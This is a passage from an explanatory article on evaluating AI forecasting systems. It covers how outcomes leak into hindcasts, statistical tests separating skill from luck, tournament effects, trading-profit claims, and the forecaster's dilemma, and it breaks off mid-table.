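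Mason prefers retroactive forecasts, in which the forecaster fits the method only to the early years and then predicts the later ones. These can slightly understate the method's current skill, because it now has more data to learn from. More seriously, the forecaster usually already knows which predictors worked over the whole period. Withholding the data doesn't remove that knowledge, so Mason wants a strong theoretical reason for each predictor before any hindcast begins.

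In a test on past events, a few numbers from the future can leak into a regression, whereas a language model may have been trained on the news report of the outcome.

### How the answer reaches an AI forecaster

Paleka and colleagues describe how an answer can leak even to a forecaster with no information about the event. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so a researcher building a hindcast in 2025 might include it. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that is told the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet and the answer must be "no".

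The same reasoning works in the other direction for questions with distant deadlines, which can only settle early as "yes". Halawi and colleagues built a dataset from questions that settled between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had settled early and needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a similar reason. If an honest forecaster would have said 50% on these questions, deducing all the answers would improve the mean Brier score by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second. A test can avoid this problem by including a question only if both answers could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This rule would exclude the Sudan question regardless of its outcome, because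 "no" could not be confirmed before 2036.

Questions written from later news give answers away more subtly, because newspapers rarely mention things that didn't happen. One dataset, by Dai and colleagues, asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question itself suggests that something like it happened. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective. Even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with over 80% accuracy. Dai and colleagues had added altered copies of questions with the opposite answer, which helps, but the questions are still oddly detailed.

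Questions generated from news articles also miss topics that drop out of the news. If a company closes in early 2025, journalists soon stop writing about it, so a generator that uses their articles will probably never produce a question about the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025. That would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

Search is a third source of leakage. Search engines can exclude pages published after a given date, but publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a page from 2019 may carry a sidebar with today's headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result dated 14 January highlighted the prize.

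Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently shows the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. This result gives a forecaster a hint that the institute will matter.

A filter for articles that mention later events misses some of them, and it may also remove pages that originally contained misleading reports, which would have hurt an honest forecaster's score. Safer options are a frozen archive of dated pages or a simple keyword search that was not trained on later data. Both usually provide less useful material, so the hindcast tests a weaker system than the one its developers would use.

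The last route for leakage is the model's own training. Developers publish a cutoff date for training data to tell users when answers may become unreliable, but they don't promise that the data contains nothing newer. The date may cover only the main training run, while later training on users' preferences adds newer information. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave October 2023 as its cutoff and denied knowing of any meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. This isn't proof of leakage, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. A model's release date is a firm limit on what it can know if nobody has modified the model since and its standing instructions contain no newer facts. The instructions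 for Claude's app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024.

### Asking a model to forget

Many hindcasts prompt the model to answer as if it were some past date. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether this works. They collected 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. To measure knowledge, they dropped the numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value, and weighted the rate decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would give no advantage. Guessing would then score about 27%.

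GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the answers. It still got 61% right among those it reported not knowing. A researcher who kept only that second group would therefore have kept many questions whose answers GPT-5 had learned. Telling it to assume a date before the outcome cut the share of answers it reported knowing from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy.

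A published cutoff can also be too late. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy on these facts fell to chance for events after mid-2021. It may well remember more famous events from between those dates, so the cutoff for one kind of fact is a poor guide to the cutoff for another. Qian and colleagues also tested small models that other researchers had trained only on text from before fixed dates. This training avoids leakage, but the models scored near chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.

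*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked the same question about forecasting. Nine models answered 470 settled Metaculus questions under instructions to use only knowledge from before a given date. If the instructions had worked, the models should have done equally well on questions that settled before and after their real cutoffs, but their Brier scores differed by 52%. Leakage surely explains some of that gap, but comparing scores before and after the cutoff can't show how much.

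### Why the before-and-after check fails

The standard test for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied a version of this test to questions that could not have leaked. They gave each of five leading models only the ForecastBench market questions that settled at least 30 days after its training cutoff. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its performance relative to the crowd forecast in the two halves.

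Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score, because their knowledge had aged. Researchers would normally read this pattern as leakage, but none of these models could have memorised any of the outcomes. A model whose training ended in January has a better picture of the world in March than in November, while the crowd keeps reading the news. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, showed no significant difference only because it was so new that its questions covered just a few months. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to those same months, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

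Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. It is legitimate knowledge, but it fades with distance from the same date at which leakage stops, so the two are easy to confuse. They prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can never separate them. Let g be the time from the cutoff to the day a question settles, negative if it settles before the cutoff, and let x be its difficulty. The average squared error that a researcher observes is

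m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

where m₀ is the error the model would make with legitimate information only, and L is the reduction due to leakage. L is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it. The researcher wants B, the average of L over questions that settled before the cutoff. But recency can give m₀ any shape, so the data fit every value of B in the range

0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − (average observed error before the cutoff)

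If a model scores 0.12 on those questions, leakage could have improved its score by anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The upper end is unrealistic, because the model without leakage would have to be certain and wrong every time. If we assume it would do no worse than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, the range is still 0 to 0.13. More questions would make the 0.12 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a hindcast is free of leakage either, because leakage may be hiding a difference that would otherwise appear.

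### What partial memory is worth

To work out where leakage does the most damage, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome:

p = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w is 0 if the model remembers nothing useful and 1 if it knows the answer. The distance left between forecast and outcome is 1 − w times the honest distance, so the squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest Brier score b₀. The saving is

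b₀ − (1 − w)² b₀ = w(2 − w) b₀

A vague memory therefore helps a great deal. With w = 0.5, the model gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright, and with w = 0.3 it gets 51%.

Suppose a model without leakage would give an event a 50% chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score would be 0.25. If leakage with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 75%, the score drops to 0.0625, an improvement of 0.1875. If this happens on one question in ten and the others are clean, the mean score for the whole test improves by about 0.019. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best language models on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year, so partial leakage on a tenth of the questions can improve a score by about as much as a year of AI progress.

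The saving also depends on how wrong the model would have been without leakage. If it would have given 95% to an event that happened, leakage saves almost nothing. If it would have given 10%, the same w of 0.5 saves 0.61. Leakage therefore helps most on surprises, which are also the questions where a forecaster can beat the crowd by a wide margin. As a result, an AI forecaster with leaked information will seem especially good at predicting what everyone else missed.

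### Two ways to measure leakage

Since the scores can't reveal leakage by themselves, the researcher has to bring in something from outside. Zhang and Stadie propose two options.

If the cutoff date is known, the researcher can look for a sudden jump in the model's error at that date. Error should rise only gradually as the model's legitimate knowledge goes out of date, but it should jump where the model's memory of outcomes stops. If the average error is 0.10 just before the cutoff and 0.15 just after it, the jump of 0.05 measures leakage near that date. It is a poor guide to leakage on questions from a year earlier, which the model may remember better because people have written more about them. The jump can also understate leakage, because text about the final weeks before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, and some outcomes in the weeks after it, such as the result of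 an election with decisive polls, were already practically certain.

The alternative is to compare the tested model with a second model that can't have memorised any of the outcomes, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the tested model's average Brier score is 0.06 higher on questions after its cutoff than on questions before it, and the second model's score rises by 0.04 between the same two sets. The second model's increase must come from recency or harder questions, which leaves 0.02 of the tested model's increase for leakage. Adding 0.02 to the tested model's Brier score before the cutoff gives a corrected score.

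The clean model can be better or worse overall than the tested model, but its knowledge has to go out of date in the same way. This is difficult to check because nobody can observe how the tested model would have performed before the cutoff without leakage. If the clean model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its performance will change little between the two periods, and the tested model's normal benefit from recent knowledge will be counted as leakage.

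Zhang and Stadie also tried asking the same question in several wordings and looking for statistical signs of partial memorization. This method can only detect leakage, and it misses the worst case, in which the model has fully memorized the answer. It also failed their own stability check on real data.

### Testing the methods on planted leakage

To test whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie created a known amount of leakage. They further trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents for one model stated the real outcomes, while those for the other had the same topics, sources and lengths but omitted the outcomes. The number of times each document appeared varied at random between questions, from 0 to 64.

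The first model's advantage rose steadily with the number of document copies. It was indistinguishable from zero for questions without documents, about 0.01 for one copy, about 0.04 for 16 and 0.063 for 64. At 64 copies, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula w(2 − w)b₀ described most of these results well but predicted too large an advantage on the hardest questions. The model apparently relied less on a memory that contradicted the forecast it would otherwise have made, with w falling from about 0.5 to 0.16.

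The jump method found the leakage at the right date. The model trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052, compared with an insignificant 0.012 for its twin. But the true average improvement from leakage was 0.024, less than half the jump. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the model learned to predict "no" more often. This did little harm to its scores on the earlier questions, where few answers were "yes", but worsened them on the later ones, where 36% were. So the jump included worse scores after the cutoff as well as better scores before it. Zhang and Stadie therefore treat a jump in a commercial model as a sign of leakage, but not as a direct measure of how much to correct the score.

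### Results for frontier models

Zhang and Stadie first looked for jumps at the published cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, using two newer models for comparison. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff.

They then compared five models with GPT-5, a clean comparison because its training data ended in September 2024 and all the questions settled in 2025 or 2026. The five models did better on questions from before July 2025 than on later ones, by between 0.006 and 0.060. GPT-5 also did better on the earlier questions, by about 0.040. Subtracting that gap leaves differences between −0.034 and +0.020, and none of the positive ones is statistically significant. When GPT-3.5-Turbo is used as a deliberately poor comparison, the largest difference rises from 0.020 to 0.055, which shows how easily a bad match can create apparent leakage. GPT-5 may not be an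 ideal match either, since two of the negative differences are significant and leakage should not make a model worse.

These results don't rule out leakage, because the smallest effect the tests could reliably detect was between about 0.05 and 0.11, depending on the model and method. The leakage in the worked example above was 0.019, which is equivalent to a year of progress, and these tests would usually have missed it.

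One test did find a drop in a model's advantage at its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's hindcasts with live forecasts by two older models from the same family, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. The live forecasts came from ForecastBench's archive and were submitted before the outcomes were known, so they can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

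This is good evidence of leakage, though the estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and jumps at dates without a cutoff reached 0.048 in the same analysis. Comparing hindcasts with live forecasts might also produce a jump for reasons unrelated to memory. To check, Zhang and Stadie made the same comparison for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has an earlier cutoff and should have had no jump in December 2025. They found a jump of 0.031, but the interval, from −0.019 to 0.328, is too wide to show whether the comparison itself produces one. The earlier test of GPT-5.5 against newer models gave a statistically insignificant estimate of 0.034, which is probably too low because the newer models' training data ran to January 2026 and they may have memorised the same outcomes.

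This is likely to inflate GPT-5.5's hindcast scores on questions from 2025, but it doesn't affect the model's live forecasts.

### When memory makes forecasts worse

Models sometimes misremember past events, but the formula for partial memory assumes that leaked information always pulls a forecast towards the truth. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, asked four frontier models about 1,300 Polymarket questions that settled in 2023 and 2024. An answer earned one point if the outcome and the supporting facts were right, half a point if the outcome was right but the facts contained clear errors, and nothing if the outcome was wrong. For each question to be forecast, they then looked up how well the model had remembered the ten most similar past questions.

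Forecasts were worst when models recalled similar events incorrectly. According to their regression, a model that recalled all ten neighbours incorrectly would have a squared error about 0.20 higher than one that partly recalled all ten. A model that recalled none of them would have an error about 0.07 higher than the same baseline. Developers could treat incorrect recall as a warning sign. For instance, they could test what a model recalls about past coalition collapses before trusting its forecast of the next one.

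The evidence for this use is still thin. Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that richer training data on a topic may improve both memory and forecasts. Their open questions, with dates up to 2030, have no outcomes yet, so they measured how far the forecasts were from the market price. This measure counts every disagreement with the market as an error, even when the model is right. The settled questions have outcomes, but they date from before the models' training ended, so a model that forecasts one well may be remembering the outcome.

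False memories also complicate the measurement of leakage. Zhang and Stadie point out that their two main methods measure the net effect of memory, so helpful and misleading memories can cancel out. A model could then show no leakage on average even if memory strongly affected its scores on individual questions.

### What live tests fix and what they cost

A live test prevents leakage by any of these routes, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Zhang and Stadie recommend live testing wherever it is feasible, even though their own methods are meant to make hindcasts usable.

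The main drawback of live testing is that it is slow. The live test of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster produced only 64 settled questions, while its hindcasts covered hundreds. Developers also can't repeat a live test. To learn whether a new search tool helps, they can rerun last year's questions overnight with and without it, or run both versions live and wait months, by which time the underlying model may be out of date.

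A common compromise is to use hindcasts to choose between designs and live tests to support claims about skill. This is sensible as long as the designs use the same model and sources, because leakage then affects them about equally. Comparing different models by hindcast is riskier because a model with a later cutoff has had more chances to memorise outcomes. The El Niño results also show that an advantage available to all can still change the ranking.

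Hindcasts can also differ from live forecasts for reasons other than leakage. When Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5 old questions, its probabilities were on average 2.9 percentage points higher than those it had submitted live for the same questions. They attribute the difference to how the two sets of forecasts were produced.

Archived live forecasts become more useful with age because they can serve as a leakage-free reference for later hindcasts, as they did for GPT-5.5. They cost little to store, and nobody can recreate them afterwards.

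A clean hindcast is barely possible for questions that take years to settle. To run one for a five-year forecast in December 2026, a researcher would need a model whose training data ended by December 2021. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a cutoff in September 2021, would qualify, but its record would be of very little use for judging the models that people now ask about 2031.

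## Separating skill from luck

Live tests produce few settled questions, so the weaker of two forecasters often gets the better score. To judge whether a lead reflects skill, an evaluator has to compare it with the lead that chance alone could produce.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same questions

The best starting point is the difference in score on each question. If one forecaster says 70%, another says 60% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, and the difference is −0.07. Let d̄ be the average of these differences over n questions, and s their standard deviation. Then

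standard error = s / √n
test statistic = d̄ / standard error

If the forecasters are equally good and the questions are independent, the statistic falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes much of the noise, because a surprising outcome worsens both scores. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* gives Brier scores of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.154 for GPT-4.1 on 334 questions, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.014. If the two models had answered different questions, the gap of 0.019 would have a standard error of 0.017 and would not be statistically significant. But they answered the same questions. If their squared errors had a correlation of 0.8 (an illustrative figure), the standard error would be about 0.0085, less than half the gap.

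*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a quick upper limit on the standard error of the gap between two forecasters' Brier scores. If their probabilities typically differ by δ over n questions, the standard error is at most δ/√n. For a typical difference of 10 percentage points and 100 questions, that is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. MacKay won the York mathematics department's tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, over a colleague who had submitted the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that the win was probably luck.

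Economists usually make this comparison with the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995. It uses the same ratio but allows for correlation between successive differences, which arises whenever forecast periods overlap. Suppose two forecasters predict inflation three months ahead, every month for three years. Consecutive forecasts share two of their three months, and forecasts two months apart share one, so the correlations between their differences might be 0.67 and 0.33. The variance of the average is then 1 + 2 × (0.67 + 0.33) = 3 times as large as for independent forecasts, so the 36 forecasts estimate the average as precisely as 12 independent ones would.

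The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval without a formula. The evaluator draws n questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, recalculates the average difference, and does this several thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

A bootstrap can only resample the cases it has, which is a weakness when a few of them dominate the result. Mason describes 30 years of rainfall forecasts for Kalbarri in Western Australia. Their correlation with the observed rainfall was 0.39, with a 90% bootstrap interval from 0.08 to 0.64, which seems to show some skill. Without the three wettest years, the correlation fell to 0.08. An evaluator of AI forecasters can make the same check by removing the two or three questions that contributed most to a forecaster's lead.

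### How many questions a fair test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To detect a gap g with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a paired test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / g²

questions. Take a standard deviation of 0.15, which is roughly what two forecasters produce if they typically differ by 15 percentage points on uncertain questions. A gap of 0.01 in the Brier score then requires 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0001, or about 1,760 independent questions. A gap of 0.02 requires only 441, because the number falls with the square of the gap. With the 57 settled market questions behind ForecastBench's human baseline, the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect would be about 0.056.

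In small contests, the worse forecaster often wins. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), Nikos Bosse of Metaculus simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and several others whose forecasts contain random noise. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster on logarithmic score in about 24% of 50-question contests. One with twice as much noise won about 8% of them. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in quality, a paired test gave a significant result less than half the time.

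A reader of Bosse's post offered a simpler version in which every event has a 45% chance of happening. An accurate forecaster says 45% each time, and an inaccurate one says 55%. The inaccurate forecaster scores better whenever more than half of the events happen. The probability of this is 24% with 51 questions and still 8% with 201.

### Questions that settle together

These calculations assume independent questions. If the questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the number needed rises from 1,760 to about 3,900.

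When comparing two forecasters, the correlation that matters is between their score differences on related questions. An election may settle 20 questions in one night, but if both forecasters gave the same probabilities for all 20, their scores on those questions will be equal. Correlation makes the comparison least reliable when the forecasters disagree about who will win and carry that disagreement into every related question.

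Meteorologists constantly deal with correlated scores, because weather persists from day to day and covers large areas. Their simplest tool is the effective sample size. If each day's score difference has a correlation of r with the previous day's, n days count as roughly n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. Questions about wars produce similar sequences. Suppose a test asks every day for 90 days whether a front line will move in the coming week, and the score differences have a day-to-day correlation of 0.9. The 90 questions then count as fewer than five independent ones. Scores are even more closely linked when several forecasts answer the same question, because they share an outcome. The AIA Forecaster's 1,610 forecasts on market questions, for example, had only 322 outcomes.

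Slow changes in conditions can reduce the effective sample further. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, warn that tests of AI weather models have covered one or a few years at best, a short time compared with the timescales of some atmospheric processes. They recommend bootstrapping or cross-validation over multiple years. A season of questions about world events has the same limitation, since it may contain one financial panic or none.

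Meteorologists using a block bootstrap resample runs of consecutive days instead of single days, which preserves the correlation within each run. They resample whole weather maps to preserve the correlation between places. For world events, a block would be all the questions that depend on one event, such as an election, a war or a market crash. A test with 200 questions that depend on five elections therefore has only five blocks, which is too few for a reliable bootstrap. Even a forecaster who did better than another in all five elections might have been lucky, because one of two equally good forecasters would do so 1 time in 16.

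When researchers test skill at many places at once, some places will pass by chance, as with the 50 rainfall predictors. If they test forecasts with no skill at 40 independent locations, using the 5% level, five or more locations will pass about 5% of the time. Neighbouring locations share their weather, so lucky results come in groups, and five passes may be common. In 1983, Livezey and Chen proposed testing the whole map of results at once, which meteorologists call testing for field significance. The researcher simulates many maps with no real skill but realistic spatial correlation, and checks how often they contain at least as many passes as the real one.

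An evaluator who compares two forecasters on 40 share prices or 40 countries can work out how many of the 40 tests would pass by chance, even when a single crash affects them all. One way is to swap the two forecasters' scores at random, making the same swap on all questions that depend on one market movement, and count the tests that pass. The evaluator repeats this many times.

DelSole and Tippett's 2016 random-walk test compares two forecasters by which one is closer to the outcome in each case, ignoring by how much. The path starts at zero and moves up one step when forecaster A is closer and down one step when B is. If each is equally likely to be closer and the cases are independent, the path should end within ±1.96√n of zero after n cases about 95% of the time. The path also shows when a lead arose. If nearly all of A's steps came from questions that settled during one week of falling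 share prices, those steps probably reflect one correct guess, and the evaluator should count that week as one step.

The test can reward exaggeration in probability forecasts. If an event has a true chance of 70%, then seven times out of ten a forecaster who says 80% will be closer to the outcome than one who says 70%, but the first forecaster's expected Brier score will be worse.

### When hundreds of systems compete

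A winner's score is weaker evidence of skill when a contest has more entrants. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants. The best contestant's probabilities were exactly right, and the worst contestant's were off by 30 percentage points. The more accurate forecaster usually won one-on-one contests, but the winner of the full tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

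This happens because the most accurate contestants make almost the same forecasts and get almost the same score. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 0.25. A forecaster who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected score of 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.018 over 100 questions. With many such contestants, a few will beat 0.25 by luck, and Aldous estimates a winning score of around 0.23.

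When Aldous made all the contestants less accurate, with errors from 15 to 45 percentage points, better forecasters did win more often than worse ones, though less reliably than one might expect. The model treats contestants' errors as independent, as Aldous acknowledges, but real contestants read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. AI forecasters built on the same few language models probably share errors even more, so 300 entries may amount to far fewer separate attempts.

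Correlated questions make bold forecasts much more likely to win, as in the earlier example of a single election that decides every question. If 100 questions depend on five even-odds elections, 20 on each, an honest forecaster still scores 0.25. Fifty bold entrants each pick a side in every election and forecast 90% or 10% accordingly. Their expected score is much worse, at 0.41, but each has a 1 in 32 chance of picking all five winners. There is an 80% chance that at least one of them does and tops the leaderboard with a score of 0.01. If the 100 questions were independent, the chance that any of the 50 would beat the honest forecaster would be less than one in a thousand.

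Consistent results over several contests are better evidence of skill. Aldous quotes research on superforecasters that found that one year's top performers stayed highly accurate the next, across hundreds of questions. For AI forecasters, such evidence is still weak. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, two humans and two bots from the top ten of the spring Metaculus Cup were also in the top ten partway through the summer one. It also reports that another successful bot had fallen to 40th. If 50 equally skilled entrants had answered most of the questions in both contests, luck alone would put four or more of the first top ten in the second about 10% of the time.

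Statisticians have two common ways to correct for many entrants. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. False discovery control is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the entries declared significant. Suppose 300 systems enter and only 20 are truly better than the market price. An uncorrected test with a 5% error rate will pass about 14 of the other 280 by luck. If it also detects 16 of the 20 better systems, nearly half of the 30 declared winners are false.

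The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which meteorologists also use for maps of local tests. The evaluator sorts the p-values of the m entries from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

kth smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × 5%

The first k entries count as discoveries. Dominus applied this procedure to 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. For any to count, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.000095, or the two smallest below 0.00019, and so on. The best entry's p-value of 0.004 would have passed only if at least 42 others had been about as low, but the third-lowest was 0.035. In a simpler check without the correction, Dominus found that 437 of the 527 did significantly worse than the market. Two of the other 90 did significantly better, about as many as would be expected by chance if all 90 were exactly as good as the market.

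Correcting for multiple tests sets such a strict standard that a system with a small but real advantage will usually fail. Entering the system in a new contest is a fairer way to check its skill, because it is then tested only once and its earlier luck doesn't carry over.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus uses this approach in FutureEval. It selects the ten best bots using questions that the professional forecasters don't answer, then compares the bots as a team with ten professionals on a separate set of questions. If Metaculus selected the bots by their results on that second set, the team's score would include the luck that helped get its members selected.

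For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the bot team's probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. Negative scores favour the professionals. The results so far, from Wilson and from the spring analysis by Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, are:

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
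| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The summer interval is a calculation from the published p-value of 0.935.)

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. In summer 2026, the shortfall was 0.3%.

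The gap shrank by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. This improvement is about four times its standard error, too large to be chance. The change from spring to summer was not significant (p = 0.784), and the first four seasons show no clear trend.

The summer data show no sign of a difference between the two teams, but the p-value of 0.935 doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equally good. The data are also compatible with a 6-point lead for either the professionals or the bots. The summer result is weaker evidence of equality than the spring result, which had a larger gap but a narrower interval.

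To argue that bots and professionals forecast equally well, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. The spring result just passes with a limit of 5 points but fails with a limit of 2, and the summer result fails with either. Detecting a real gap of one point would take about 2,600 questions if scores varied as much as they did in spring. The professionals answered 99 scorable questions that season, so at three seasons a year, collecting that many would take nearly nine years, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

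The choice of test also affects the spring result. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 questions, which puts them about 27 steps ahead in a random walk. That exceeds the 95% limit of 19.5 steps, so they won clearly by this test. The average scores were nearly tied because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The professionals may have made bolder forecasts, which would win them many questions by a little and lose them a few by a lot. The average score is the better guide to overall quality because it is proper, but someone who wants the team that is usually closer would prefer the professionals.

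The result applies to these particular teams. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far behind the professionals. At least in spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots forecast during the last hour and a half. Individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

### Trading profits as evidence

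Developers of AI forecasters also cite their systems' financial returns. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the founder of the company Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls.

Profit has advantages as evidence of skill. Trading is live, so outcomes can't leak, and a trader makes money only by knowing or doing something that the market price doesn't already reflect.

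Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi result if the report of it is complete. When every bet is fair, the expected value of an account never changes, so no strategy can turn $35 into $2 million with a probability above 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck becomes more plausible if the founder ran many accounts and mentioned only the best one, or if tens of thousands of people tried similar strategies, since those who lost their $35 are unlikely to talk about it publicly.

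The stock-market result is much easier to get by chance. Suppose the 25% is one year's return above the market, and such a portfolio's return normally varies by 15 percentage points a year. An unskilled manager would then do this well about 5% of the time, so we would expect about one in 20 companies to succeed by luck.

A tiny advantage can produce a large profit if a machine uses it thousands of times, so even a profit that isn't luck is a poor measure of how accurate the forecasts are. MacKay explains that a gambler who always stakes the fraction of their money that maximises long-run growth (Kelly betting) multiplies their money by an amount whose logarithm equals their total advantage over the bookmaker in the logarithmic score. Turning $35 into $2 million takes a total advantage of ln(57,000), or about 11 nats. Spread over 200 bets a week for 30 weeks, this is only 0.0018 nats per bet,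 close to the 0.0012 nats that Vaticinus Research found language models add to the market price on average. The real advantage must have been larger, because fees reduce profits and small markets don't accept large bets.

The article gives a similar explanation. A person may need hours to find a mispriced market and estimate the probability, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. The founder also said the result was impossible to repeat, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits.

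Speed alone can produce profits too. If a court announces a ruling at 9:00 and the price adjusts by 9:05, a program that buys at 9:01 makes money by reacting to the news sooner than other traders. Profits also come only from the markets the AI chose to enter, where it disagreed most with the price, so they don't show how it would do on questions that someone else picked.

A complete record of trades, including all losing accounts, would make the claim much stronger. An evaluator could then compare the AI's probabilities with the price at the time of each trade and an hour or a day later. If the advantage disappears within the hour, it came from speed. It would be better still to have the AI's forecasts for the markets where it chose not to trade.

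A lack of profit doesn't prove a lack of skill either. MacKay's forecasts beat the bookmakers' odds by less than the margin built into those odds, so betting on the forecasts would probably have lost money.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a war or a financial crash, people look for whoever predicted it, which is a bad way to find good forecasters. Lerch and colleagues showed why in 2017 and called the problem the forecaster's dilemma.

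Scoring only the events that happened can make a worse forecaster look better. In the earlier example, Ben said 60% for 20 events, of which 12 happened, and 10% for another 80, of which 8 happened. Suppose Emil says 95% for all 100. On the 20 events that happened across both groups, Emil's Brier score is 0.0025 and Ben's is 0.42. Lower scores are better, so a journalist who looks only at those events will conclude that Emil is the better forecaster. On all 100, Emil scores 0.72 and Ben scores 0.12.

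A proper score doesn't help if the evaluator selects cases by their outcome. When only events that happened count, a forecast of 100% is always best, so forecasters who expect this do best by always raising the alarm. For example, if the evaluator checks only surprising AI breakthroughs, someone who predicts a breakthrough every month will have predicted all of them.

An evaluator who cares mainly about extreme events has two valid options. One is to select cases using only information available when the forecasts were made, such as all countries that had troops massing on their borders, whether or not war followed. The other is a weighted proper score, which keeps all the cases but gives more weight to the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. For a quantity such as monthly deaths in a conflict, the evaluator picks several thresholds and calculates

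weighted score = sum over thresholds of weight × (stated probability of exceeding it − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if deaths exceed the threshold and 0 if they don't. The weights depend on the thresholds and never on what happened, so honest probabilities still get the best expected score.

Suppose deaths exceed 1,000 in 10% of months and 10,000 in 1% of months. A careful forecaster states exactly these probabilities, while an alarmist says 60% and 30%. The evaluator gives the higher threshold three times the weight of the lower one. The average scores, where lower is better, are:

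| | Only months above 10,000 deaths | All months |
|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 3.75 | 0.12 |
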